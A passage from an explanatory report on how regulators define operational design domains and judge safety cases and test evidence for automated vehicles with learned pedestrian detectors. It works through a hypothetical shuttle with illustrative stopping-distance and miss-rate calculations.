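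The UN drafters also changed how they describe the edge of the ODD. In May 2026 a UNECE proposal replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in two rows of an Annex 7 table with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The weaker term is right, because a shuttle standing in a traffic lane in fog has reduced its risk but not necessarily minimised it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a compromise in the draft guidance, under which the text on operating outside the ODD refers to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", and to a failure to meet the ODD conditions instead of a "violation". One vehicle can have several features, such as motorway driving and parking, each with its own ODD.

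ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, is a taxonomy of the conditions that an ODD can include, so neither the EU nor the UN had to invent a vocabulary for them. Its three main branches are scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the vehicle itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation saw no clear benefit in regulators demanding more detail than the standard provides. The taxonomy helps an examiner notice that a maker has left out hail or tunnels, but it cannot be used to work out which limits the maker's detector needs.

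China treats omissions more strictly, if 车圈寻访社 (2026), a motoring account on the web portal Sina, describes the national standard GB/T 45312-2025 correctly. The maker must declare every condition on the standard's list "allowed" or "not allowed". The system must keep recognising allowed conditions and drive normally in them, and in any other listed condition it must either not switch on or withdraw safely. The standard defines some conditions numerically, such as a visibility class of 200 to 500 metres, and covers the state of the occupants and the vehicle as well as the surroundings.

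### Why readable conditions can miss a network's failures

The shuttle can be inside its operational design domain (ODD) and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. For example, the woman in the dark raincoat, whom the shuttle's detector scored at 0.31, could step out at half past four in December, when rain is falling at 1 mm an hour, the light sensor reads 40 lux and visibility is 300 metres. These conditions satisfy every row of the ODD table.

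People choose ODD conditions that they can name and measure, such as rainfall. A network's errors depend on patterns in the pixels, which may correlate only loosely with those conditions. Low sun on a wet road can blind the camera ten minutes after the rain has stopped, when the rain sensor reads zero, and this endangers pedestrians. Steady rain at 4 mm an hour under a grey sky is outside the ODD but may not affect the detector's accuracy, in which case the only harm is that a service is cancelled unnecessarily.

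An average miss rate for a named condition can hide a much higher rate in part of that condition. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in light rain overall, but one in 25 when the sun is low and the road reflects it, which happens in 2 per cent of light-rain encounters. These encounters contribute 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 to the overall miss rate of 0.001. They therefore account for four-fifths of the misses, but the term "light rain" does not distinguish them from the rest.

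An ODD written as a table also treats its conditions as if they acted separately. Dusk, drizzle and a worn road marking may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Seven conditions with two extremes each have 2⁷ = 128 combinations of extremes, and the network may perform worst under a combination that is not among them. The maker can exclude a bad combination, for instance by forbidding trips towards a low sun on a wet road, but only after finding it, and some weaknesses may be hard to name.

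The maker can exclude snow from the ODD, but it cannot exclude pedestrians in raincoats just because its detector has trouble with them. The EU regulation requires the system to respond appropriately to relevant road users within the ODD, such as pedestrians, wheelchair users and people on scooters. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) identifies three ways in which the regulation copes with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect: the ODD, scenario-based tests and surveillance after sale. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty and leaves it to continual adjustment once vehicles are on the market. The ODD fits this conclusion, since a maker will discover some of the missing rows only after passengers have started using the shuttle.

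### When the monitor is a neural network too

The clock, map and light sensor in the shuttle's table are conventional parts that an engineer can test in the usual way. But the shuttle recognises fog, snow and lane markings with neural networks that read camera images, and these can fail in the same way as the pedestrian detector, possibly at the same moment.

Suppose that in fog the detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and the fog monitor fails to register the fog in 5 per cent of encounters. If the two errors were independent, both would happen in 0.5 per cent of encounters. But the monitor may miss the same kind of fog that makes pedestrians hard to detect, such as a thin haze lit from behind. If the detector misses 60 per cent of pedestrians in those cases, the joint rate is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 per cent, six times as high. Such an overlap is more likely if the monitor and the detector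 share a camera, and less likely if the monitor is a roadside visibility meter, which works on a different principle.

Engineers can also monitor the network directly and leave the weather aside. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. The simplest method treats a low score from the detector as a warning, which is no help with confident errors. Another compares the network's internal state with its usual range. If *z* is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for an image, μ the average of those lists over the training images and Σ their covariance (how much the numbers vary, and vary together), the monitor calculates

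D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. With a single number that averages 4.0 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6.0 gives D = 4, four standard deviations from normal. A third method trains several networks from different starting weights and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

All of these measure how unfamiliar an image is or how unsure the networks are about it, not how dangerous the situation is. Christmas lights along the route might produce a large D even though the detector works perfectly. D might be small for the woman in the raincoat, because the network represents the image much like one of an ordinary hedge at dusk, and the training data contain thousands of those. Several networks trained on the same images may all fail to detect her. A laser scanner that detects solid objects without classifying them would protect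 her better than any measure of unfamiliarity.

The threshold is also a problem. If the shuttle's monitor makes one judgement a second for twelve hours, it makes 43,200 a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would stop the shuttle about 43 times a day. Limiting needless stops to one a week would require a rate of about one in 300,000. The maker could require three alarms in a row before the shuttle stops, which would remove isolated errors. But successive images look alike, so errors tend to come in runs, and the shuttle would travel almost 17 metres at full speed during the two extra seconds.

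Slowing down is often a better response than stopping. The EU regulation allows a system's control strategy to include temporary restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed. Halving the shuttle's speed to 15 km/h cuts its stopping distance from 8.4 metres to under 3, by the car-brake formula, and a false alarm then delays the passengers only a little. An out-of-distribution monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it only slows the shuttle, but it would be poor evidence that the shuttle will always detect that it has left its ODD.

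### Narrow or broad, and who decides where

A narrow ODD suits a learned component. On a fixed route, the maker can photograph the whole route in every season and train the detector on the backgrounds it will encounter. The maker also has fewer tests to pass, since the EU regulation does not require any listed test scenario that lies outside the ODD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that makers already have good reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition takes more work to validate. That argument holds for precision, but makers have less reason to keep the ODD narrow, because a shuttle that stops whenever it drizzles will be hard to sell.

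Every limit that protects the detector also makes the shuttle rely more on the monitor that detects when that limit is crossed. If the maker lowered the rain limit from 2.5 to 1 mm an hour, the detector would have easier images to process, but the shuttle would reach the limit more often, and each time it would have to stop somewhere with passengers on board. Limits on place or time of day are therefore more useful than limits on weather, because a shuttle can always avoid a street or a late hour, but rain can start halfway through a trip.

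The EU regulation does not settle whether a maker should name the streets where the system will operate or describe a type of street, such as "town streets with a 30 km/h limit". *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, leaves the choice to the maker, who must justify it to the approval authority. In either case, the evidence must show that the system meets the requirements in the actual locations. Even under a general description, the authority must amend the approval if the maker adds a location, possibly after further tests. The guidance is voluntary, and the regulation prevails wherever the two conflict.

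Once the approval covers a location, Ciuffo and colleagues see no need to test further whether the system can drive there. Under the guidance, the transport authorities that decide whether the shuttle may run can still set permit conditions, provided these do not duplicate or contradict the regulation. They may ask the operator to show that the whole service is safe, including how the vehicle will handle expected local conditions. The guidance recommends that makers, operators and authorities talk early.

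In practice, the line between the approval authority's questions and the town's is hard to draw. Suppose the Dutch RDW approves the shuttle for a route in a German town beside a river. The guidance does not oblige an approval authority to run tests in every member state that the ODD covers, so the RDW may rely on evidence the maker collected in the town. The town knows that fog comes off the river on many autumn mornings. If it asks for another test of the detector in fog, it repeats the RDW's work. If it asks how often the shuttle will stop, where it will stand and who will collect the passengers, it is asking about matters that the certificate does not cover and that are clearly the town's business. The request for a fog test is harder to dismiss when the fog monitor is a neural network that may never have been exposed to this particular fog, but it is better raised with the maker and the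 RDW before approval.

The town can also change the ODD unintentionally by moving a bus stop or repainting a junction. For valet parking, the March 2026 amendment requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. Shuttle operators need a similar arrangement with whoever maintains the road. American carmakers share this concern. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation found the draft GTR unclear on how to manage changes to an ODD after certification, and conditions in the United States vary greatly from place to place.

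## Building a safety case for a learned component

The maker must also show that the shuttle is safe where it is allowed to drive. Under UN Regulation 185, it does this in a safety case, which the approval authority reviews. The regulation for a brake already contains most of the safety argument, because its drafters decided that stopping within 70 metres is good enough. For a pedestrian detector, the maker has to supply both the target and the reasons for believing that the detector meets it.

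### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that the shuttle stops in time for anyone who steps into the road at least 13 metres ahead. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as the records of 2,000 test runs. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the test runs used the same distances, clothing and light as are found on the route. Assumptions are statements the maker takes as given, for example that every passenger has a seat.

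Makers often draw the safety case as a tree. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used scheme, puts the main claim at the top, splits it into smaller claims and ends each branch in evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says the notation helps people find gaps but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For example, a box labelled "test report" doesn't show how many tests were run.

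Makers of driver assistance systems could often omit the safety argument and collect only the documents the standards required. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers this insufficient for automated driving and calls for a coherent argument about how each piece of evidence contributes to safety.

A company trying to show that its product is safe tends to notice the evidence that supports this. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned of this confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and wanted analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined its safety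 case, which missed serious dangers. The shuttle's maker could make the same error if it concluded from a year of trial runs without a collision that the detector must be good.

There is little systematic evidence on the quality of safety cases. Leveson found that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or instructions, with hardly any data on whether safety cases work. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues (2006) found enough faulty reasoning in real safety arguments to draw up a taxonomy of fallacies. The taxonomy helps reviewers, but it does not show whether products with better safety cases have fewer accidents.

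Language models could make poor safety cases harder to spot. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites attempts to draft safety cases with such models, including one for Baidu's Apollo driving software. Producing a fluent draft now takes almost no effort, while gathering the evidence may still take months of testing, so an authority should not assume that the work behind a thorough-looking document was thorough.

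### What Regulation 185 requires

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the documentation in the draft of GTR 26, the counterpart to Regulation 185, consists of a system description, a safety concept and a safety argument set out as claims, arguments and evidence. An independent reviewer must also examine the case. According to Sidley, the maker must show that it has defined its safety objectives, found and reduced the hazards, and validated the system well enough for its intended use. Any remaining risk must not be unreasonable.

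Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing tools, quotes several provisions of Regulation 185. The safety concept must explain how the maker identified its test scenarios, which must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. The maker must also state how it measures coverage of the ODD and what level it is aiming for, but the regulation does not set that level. The authority may accept the case as robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edge of the ODD.

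The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft confuses whether the system is safe with whether it complies with the regulation. The distinction matters because a shuttle could meet every listed requirement and still endanger people who crouch to tie their shoelaces, and a document organised around the list makes this danger easier to overlook. The Alliance also fears that so much documentation could freeze specifications and slow improvements. For a learned component, some of that delay may be desirable, since every retraining can change how the detector behaves.

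The draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, because outsiders would need access to trade secrets and might be hard to find. Both problems are real, but an internal reviewer is a weak protection against confirmation bias when the company has already announced a launch date.

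GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group has listed the safety-case requirements among the provisions to amend or improve. The latest version of the guidance on both texts, dated 13 November 2026, includes the structure of the safety case.

### The competent and careful human driver

Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

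US carmakers object that nobody can verify the benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft did not define the baseline or explain how a maker should demonstrate equivalence. It quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards of this kind "do not yet exist". The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) also asked NHTSA how it would measure equivalence if it adopted the benchmark. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compares the system with a human driver scenario by scenario, but describes which collisions a competent driver could prevent as a research question.

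The Alliance would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which it considers more workable. That phrase doesn't specify a number either, and in the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles it still depends on a comparison with human drivers.

Britain proposed a way to interpret the "competent and careful driver" on 31 May 2026, and a later version went to the UN experts as an amendment to the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the term is a general concept for comparison, whatever the technology. The maker should explain how it determines and applies the concept, taking national differences into account. It may combine several methods, none of which is presumed to be better than the others. The example methods are based either on a reference driver or on behaviour.

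A reference driver can be a simple model. Suppose the shuttle's maker assumes a driver who reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 km/h this driver needs 14.1 metres to stop. The shuttle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.9 metres and appears slightly safer. But this comparison applies only when both have noticed the pedestrian, and a careful driver would probably see the woman in the dark raincoat, whom the shuttle's detector missed.

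With a behaviour-based method, the maker lists what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a tall hedge near a school, and shows that the shuttle does the same. This can capture caution that never appears in crash statistics, but the tests will omit any behaviour that nobody thought to list.

Makers with large fleets can also compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). This is strong evidence about Waymo, but a shuttle not yet in passenger service has no comparable record. A comparison with drivers in general is also a less demanding test than one with careful drivers. Under the proposed UN guidance, makers should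 therefore select, process and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. For example, crash rates for all roads would be a poor benchmark for a shuttle on a 30 km/h street.

Letting the maker choose the method makes sense while researchers still disagree on it. But a maker can choose the method that favours its own system, and other countries then accept the approval under mutual recognition.

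### Which standard covers what

Six documents give makers guidance on the rest of the argument.

| Document | Question | In the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if an electrical or electronic part fails? | The camera cable comes loose |
| ISO 21448 | What happens if nothing fails but the system is not good enough? | A working camera, but the detector misses a pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | How should a maker develop and check an AI component? | The detector's data, training and tests |
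| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | How should a maker design and validate a whole automated driving system? | The complete shuttle, including its safe stop |
| UL 4600 | Which topics should the safety case of an autonomous product include? | A checklist for the whole case |
| AMLAS, from the University of York | How can a maker argue that a learned component meets its safety requirement? | A step-by-step argument for the detector |

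Regulation 185 requires a safety case, but using these documents is voluntary. Work done under them can serve as evidence, and the authority decides how much weight to give it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to go further and accept compliance with established standards as meeting the corresponding requirements for the safety management system.

In practice, makers can hardly ignore the standards. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper by engineers from TU Braunschweig and several companies, including Mercedes-Benz, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain that under product law, makers are typically expected to match the state of the art in development, which can include standards. A maker that leaves out a relevant standard therefore needs a convincing reason. They also criticize the standards for defining AI differently, with some definitions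 so broad that they include any program that follows rules written by people. ISO/PAS 8800 has a narrower definition, in which an AI model makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The shuttle's detector fits this definition, but a hand-written rule that stops the shuttle at 19:00 does not.

The standards overlap most in hazard analysis. A collision with a pedestrian is the same hazard whether a loose cable or a low score causes it, so Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the vehicle's behaviour once, before separating the causes. Engineers can then use ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for insufficient performance and ISO/PAS 8800 for errors of the AI model. The shuttle's maker would then not have to write three hazard analyses that might contradict one another.

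ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the maker has already analysed the whole vehicle and written requirements for it. The maker must then create a traceable link from those requirements to the AI component, but Nolte and colleagues find no specific method in the document for doing so.

### From stopping distance to a safety requirement

AMLAS, which York researchers published in 2021, starts from the vehicle. The maker first establishes what the learned component does in the system and which safety requirement it has to meet. For the shuttle, whose figures here are again illustrative, this begins with the distance it needs to stop from 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s:

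8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² / (2 × 4) = 4.2 + 8.7 = 12.9 metres

The first term is the distance the shuttle travels during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and the second is its braking distance at 4 m/s². The detector must therefore find a pedestrian in the shuttle's path while she is more than 13 metres away.

This calculation depends on several assumptions that a safety case could easily omit. If passengers are standing, the shuttle must limit its braking to 2.4 m/s² and needs 18.6 metres to stop. If wet leaves limit braking to 2 m/s², it needs 21.5 metres. The detector is just as good in both cases, but the claim that the shuttle stops in time is no longer true. Each assumption needs to be in the safety case, with someone responsible for keeping it true, such as an operator who forbids standing or a road crew that sweeps the leaves.

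Some pedestrians first come into view closer than 13 metres. Nolte and colleagues give an example in which a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked vehicles, and the automated vehicle is following its lane too fast to stop. They trace this hazard to a specification that did not mention hidden areas where a pedestrian might be, an omission that would cause trouble whether or not the vehicle used AI. The shuttle has the same problem at its hedge. If someone can appear six metres ahead, no detector can prevent a collision at 30 km/h, but at 18 km/h the shuttle stops in 5.6 metres. The requirement to slow down near hidden areas therefore applies to the software that chooses the speed.

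The example supports the paper's main thesis, that much of the difficulty comes from the unpredictable world vehicles drive in, and less from AI than people suppose. But Nolte and colleagues also accept that neural networks add problems, such as opacity and sensitivity to small changes in input. In the example, the detector still has to recognise the woman who steps out, even after the shuttle has slowed down at the hedge.

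The maker also has to decide how often the detector may miss someone. Suppose a person enters the shuttle's path once a day, and the maker's comparison with a careful driver allows each shuttle one collision per 1,000 years of operation, or one in 365,000 encounters. If the maker adds a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for 99 of every 100 people the detector misses, the detector may miss one person in 3,650.

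The figure of 99 in 100 has to hold for the people the detector misses, who may also be unusually hard for the scanner to detect. A dark wet coat, for example, can reflect little laser light. If the scanner stops the shuttle for only 80 of every 100 such people, the detector must miss no more than one person in 73,000. Testing the scanner on ordinary pedestrians would not show which of these limits applies.

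### Turning the requirement into data

The shuttle must detect a person before she is 13 metres away, and detection takes some time, so the maker requires it to begin at 20 metres. At that distance, a child 1.1 metres tall appears about 53 pixels high in an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree field of view. The training data must therefore include many images of children at about that pixel height. Even a large collection of close-up photographs would not help much.

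The AMLAS data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevant images for the shuttle come from a similar camera at the same height and from streets like those on its route. A complete set includes the combinations of conditions that the ODD allows, such as a wheelchair user in light rain at 10 lux. In their own example, Nolte and colleagues derive a similar requirement that the training data must contain labelled hidden areas. A single image would satisfy this requirement as written, so an examiner needs to know how many such images there are, at what distances, and which vehicles or hedges hide the view.

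To build a balanced dataset, the maker cannot rely only on what its cameras happen to record. If 2 per cent of 200,000 labelled pedestrians appear at dusk, and 5 per cent of those wear dark clothes, the dataset contains only 200 pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk. The network could do badly on all of them with little effect on its average error. The maker may have to send people in dark coats out along the route at dusk. It must then make sure that no volunteer appears in both the training data and the test data, or the network may do well on the test simply because it was trained on images of the same coats.

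How the maker divides the recordings into training and test sets matters for the same reason. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one goes into each set, the test measures little more than memorization. Splitting the data by day and by person avoids most of this problem. AMLAS also requires verification data that the developers have not seen.

Labelling errors can hide the failures that the test should find. Suppose the verification set contains 10,000 encounters, and the labellers overlook 50 pedestrians in dark clothing. The detector misses the same 50 and two others. The test report will show two misses in 9,950 encounters, about one in 5,000, which meets the limit of one in 3,650. The true rate is 52 in 10,000, or about one in 192. Checking the labels against laser scans would be better than using a second labeller, who might overlook the same pedestrians.

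UN experts have begun to discuss how to assess datasets. In September 2025, the agenda of GRVA, the WP.29 group responsible for automated vehicles, included a "Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems", which GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* lists in two documents. Guidance would not bind makers as a regulation does, but it could give authorities a common set of questions. A year later, the Dutch proposal for an AI management system also covered data, though it would have auditors examine the company's processes.

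Examining the dataset has advantages over auditing the process. An examiner can count the pedestrians it contains at 15 to 20 metres after sunset, or draw 500 images at random and have someone else relabel them. If the original labellers mislabelled 1 per cent of the images, the sample should contain about five errors. But a good dataset supports only the claim that the network had suitable data to learn from, and later tests have to check whether it learned.

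### Training and verification

Training reduces average error, which may have little to do with safety. Ordinary training can penalise missing a pedestrian at 80 metres as heavily as missing one at 14 metres, though the shuttle has plenty of time to detect the more distant one. The maker can give nearby pedestrians more weight. Its safety case should record this choice, along with the training data and settings, because otherwise nobody can later establish how the approved network was produced.

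The maker also chooses the score at which the shuttle brakes. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would have stopped the shuttle for the woman in the raincoat, who scored 0.31. It would also make the shuttle brake for more shadows and litter bins, and sudden braking can injure passengers. If the maker adjusts the threshold until the results on the verification set are good, it has in effect used that set for training and needs fresh data for the final test.

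Engineers can review the design of conventional software before they test it. Nolte and colleagues say this gives engineers a strong prior, meaning good grounds to expect that the system is safe, which the tests then confirm or refute. They cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is a development process in which engineers break requirements down until each part of the system has its own, then test each part against its requirement. No part of a neural network has the written requirement "recognise raincoats", so the case for the detector rests more heavily on its data and test results.

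Those results often concern something other than the claim. Makers usually report what share of pedestrians a network finds in single images. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 10 per cent of them. The camera takes ten images a second, so it takes eight as the shuttle goes from 20 metres to 13 metres from a pedestrian. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing her in all eight would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, which looks far better than the required one in 3,650.

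But the misses are not independent, because the woman wears the same raincoat in every image. If one person in 1,000 scores below 0.5 in all eight images, the detector fails in at least one encounter in 1,000, more than three times the permitted rate. The miss rate for single images would rise only from 10 to about 10.1 per cent. A test report based on single images could therefore be correct without supporting the claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians. The maker has to count whole encounters, and it needs many thousands of them to show a rate as low as one in 3,650.

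Nolte and colleagues endorse a call by Elena Troubitsyna and colleagues for research that connects the performance of AI models with the safety of the whole system. They suggest using behavioural competencies to make this connection, because a competency combines an outcome, such as stopping for a pedestrian, with a required level of performance. The proposal is promising, but the paper's only worked example is hypothetical and stops at the requirement for labelled hidden areas, without deriving a permitted miss rate. The arithmetic for the shuttle is simple because its speed is low and its route is fixed. For a car that changes lanes in city traffic, the maker would have to derive such limits for many manoeuvres, and the limits would depend on what other drivers do.

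### Putting the detector into the shuttle

A detector that has passed verification on a laboratory computer can still fail in the vehicle. If the shuttle's own computer slows down on a hot day and the total reaction time rises from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the stopping distance grows from 12.9 to 15.3 metres. Changes intended as improvements can also delay braking. To avoid braking for shadows, the engineers might require a score above 0.5 in three successive images. This adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and 1.7 metres to the stopping distance, and makes the shuttle more likely to react too late to someone whose score fluctuates around the threshold.

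The last step in AMLAS therefore covers deployment, and the maker should repeat part of the verification with the final camera, computer and software installed. Moving a dummy into the shuttle's path at 14 metres tests the whole chain, including any undocumented delays. The maker can run this test for only a small sample of coats and lighting conditions, so its main use is to confirm the assumptions, such as the 0.5 seconds, on which the much larger set of recorded encounters depends.

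If another company supplies the detector, the two must agree on these figures. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, notes that the new obligations extend through the supply chain to software developers. The supplier needs to know that the shuttle must stop within 13 metres, and the shuttle's maker needs to know at what distances and in what light the supplier tested. If the supplier provides only an average accuracy for single images, the maker will have to run the encounter tests itself.

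## Producing and judging test evidence

The shuttle's maker can run its encounter tests in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads. Under UN Regulation 185 these are the virtual, track and real-world "pillars" of testing, and the authority judges whether their results together support the safety case. None of these is enough on its own for a learned component. A simulator can produce a million pedestrians, but they vary only as much as the models used to generate them. A track test uses the real camera and brakes, but only a few dummies. On public roads the pedestrians are real, but very few step out in front of the shuttle.

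### What each kind of test can show

In simulation, the maker can test 10,000 cases of a child stepping out from behind a hedge in one night without endangering anyone. *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, adds that simulations can run faster than real time and scale up easily. They suit the software that chooses the shuttle's speed, because the maker can give it a list of simulated objects and check that it brakes. The pedestrian detector is harder to test this way because the simulator has to supply camera images.

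Engineers can replace parts of a simulation with real equipment, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the shuttle's own computer would process simulated input, which could reveal delays that do not appear on a faster laboratory computer. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real shuttle would drive on a track while a computer added virtual pedestrians.

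The maker can also replay recorded camera images to the detector. These images are real, but they don't change with the shuttle's actions. If the shuttle brakes, the images should show it slowing down, but the recording continues at the original speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the inputs that cause failures in tests on fixed recordings can differ from those that cause failures when the system drives.

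On a track, the maker can repeat one encounter many times with a real lens and real brakes. But the background differs from the shuttle's street, and a detector that always finds the dummy may still miss people who look nothing like it. Road tests add situations that nobody thought to stage. According to the University of York's guidance on testing highly automated driving, simulation is useful for known triggering conditions, such as low sun, but less suitable for arguing that a system can withstand unknown ones. The guidance concludes that some tests with vehicles will always be necessary.

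*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, recommends starting from the evidence a decision requires and warns against working through a fixed sequence of test environments. For the shuttle, that means simulating how it chooses its speed near the hedge, measuring its reaction time on the track, and recording pedestrians' clothing and postures on the street.

### Nominal, critical and failure situations

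Regulation 185 requires the maker's scenarios to cover three types of situation. Foretellix, which sells testing tools, summarises how the regulation defines them, and the European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has similar definitions.

| Situation | UN Regulation 185 | EU regulation | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Normal driving, with no critical or failure condition | Reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic | A pedestrian waits at a zebra crossing |
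| Critical | The system must act promptly to avoid a crash or reduce its severity | Edge cases and insufficient performance, including heavy rain or low sun in the cameras | A woman steps out from beside a hedge |
| Failure | A fault, for example in a sensor or computer, compromises the driving task | A component of the driving system or the vehicle fails | The camera cable comes loose |

"Failure" here does not include a working detector that misses the woman in the dark raincoat. A maker could unplug each camera in turn and still learn nothing about how often the detector misses people. The EU's definition of critical scenarios is more helpful for a learned component because it mentions glare, which can defeat a working camera.

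According to Foretellix, the maker must find its scenarios by data-driven, knowledge-driven and stochastic methods. For the shuttle, the maker could extract encounters from recordings of the route, ask bus drivers what people do at the stops, and draw random combinations of distance, walking speed and light. The methods partly fill each other's gaps. Recordings rarely contain near-collisions, bus drivers remember the dramatic cases, and random draws vary only the quantities that someone chose to vary.

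### What coverage means

Coverage is the degree to which the tests represent the situations that the system must handle. Regulation 185 leaves the metrics and targets to the maker. Assessors also check whether the tests are consistent and relevant. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) addresses one part of the problem, namely whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on generating scenarios and on coverage under the EU regulation.

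Annex 7 of Regulation 185, as Foretellix quotes it, allows makers to measure coverage both by the scenarios in the tests and by the behaviour and performance the system demonstrates. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the shuttle's maker runs 400 scenarios with every kind of weather in the ODD, and the shuttle always stops at least five metres from the pedestrian. The scenarios look complete, but no test came close to the limit of what the shuttle can do. The maker should add tests in which the pedestrian appears later and later, until the shuttle barely stops in time.

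The authority must verify that the "combined coverage" of all three pillars is sufficient for the claims in the safety case. This lets one kind of test fill a gap left by another, which is sensible but can conceal a weakness. For example, the track tests might take place in dry weather and the road trials might end before autumn, so that only the simulator produces fog. The combined coverage table would have no empty cells, but the claim that the detector works in fog would depend entirely on simulated fog. An examiner should ask which pillar filled each cell, particularly for conditions that change the camera images.

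The provisions Foretellix quotes from the regulation count real-world tests among the pillars, so it overstates the case when it writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The provisions imply only that total mileage is insufficient on its own. Coverage is also limited, because it does not show how often a situation occurs. If the shuttle fails 10 of 1,000 scenarios, those ten might arise once a decade or every day, and the maker needs data from the street to tell which.

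### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the detector handles *n* independent encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A hundred encounters without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 3 per cent. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American average, a maker needs about 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the required distance rises from 300 million to about 474 million miles.

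Even a system with one death per billion miles, a tenth of the benchmark rate, has a 26 per cent chance of failing this test by causing at least one death in 300 million miles. At an illustrative 180 km a day, the shuttle would need more than 7,000 years to cover that distance. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that changes to the software can also require fresh evidence.

The limit on the detector alone is easier to test. Under the shuttle's illustrative safety case, the detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 3,650, so the maker needs 3 × 3,650 = 10,950 encounters without a miss. That would take 30 years at one encounter a day on the route, but a track team that stages 40 a day could finish in about nine months. If the laser scanner is less effective, the limit tightens to one in 73,000, and the same team would need 15 years.

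These figures assume independent encounters, which a track cannot easily provide. If 50 volunteers each step out 219 times, the maker has 10,950 encounters but only 50 different people, in perhaps 50 different coats. When testing whether the detector consistently misses some kinds of people, *n* is closer to 50, and the upper bound is 6 per cent. More repetitions with the same volunteers would measure the variation from run to run but would not improve that bound. Recordings of thousands of different pedestrians would be better evidence, even though most of them never step in front of the shuttle.

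Near misses are more common than crashes, so makers can use them to estimate risk. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of near-miss indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Headway, or distance to the vehicle ahead, distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. However, a detector that misses a pedestrian would not record a near miss with her either, so the shuttle's maker would have to count near misses with another sensor, such as the laser scanner, or from roadside video.

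### Sixteen thousand combinations

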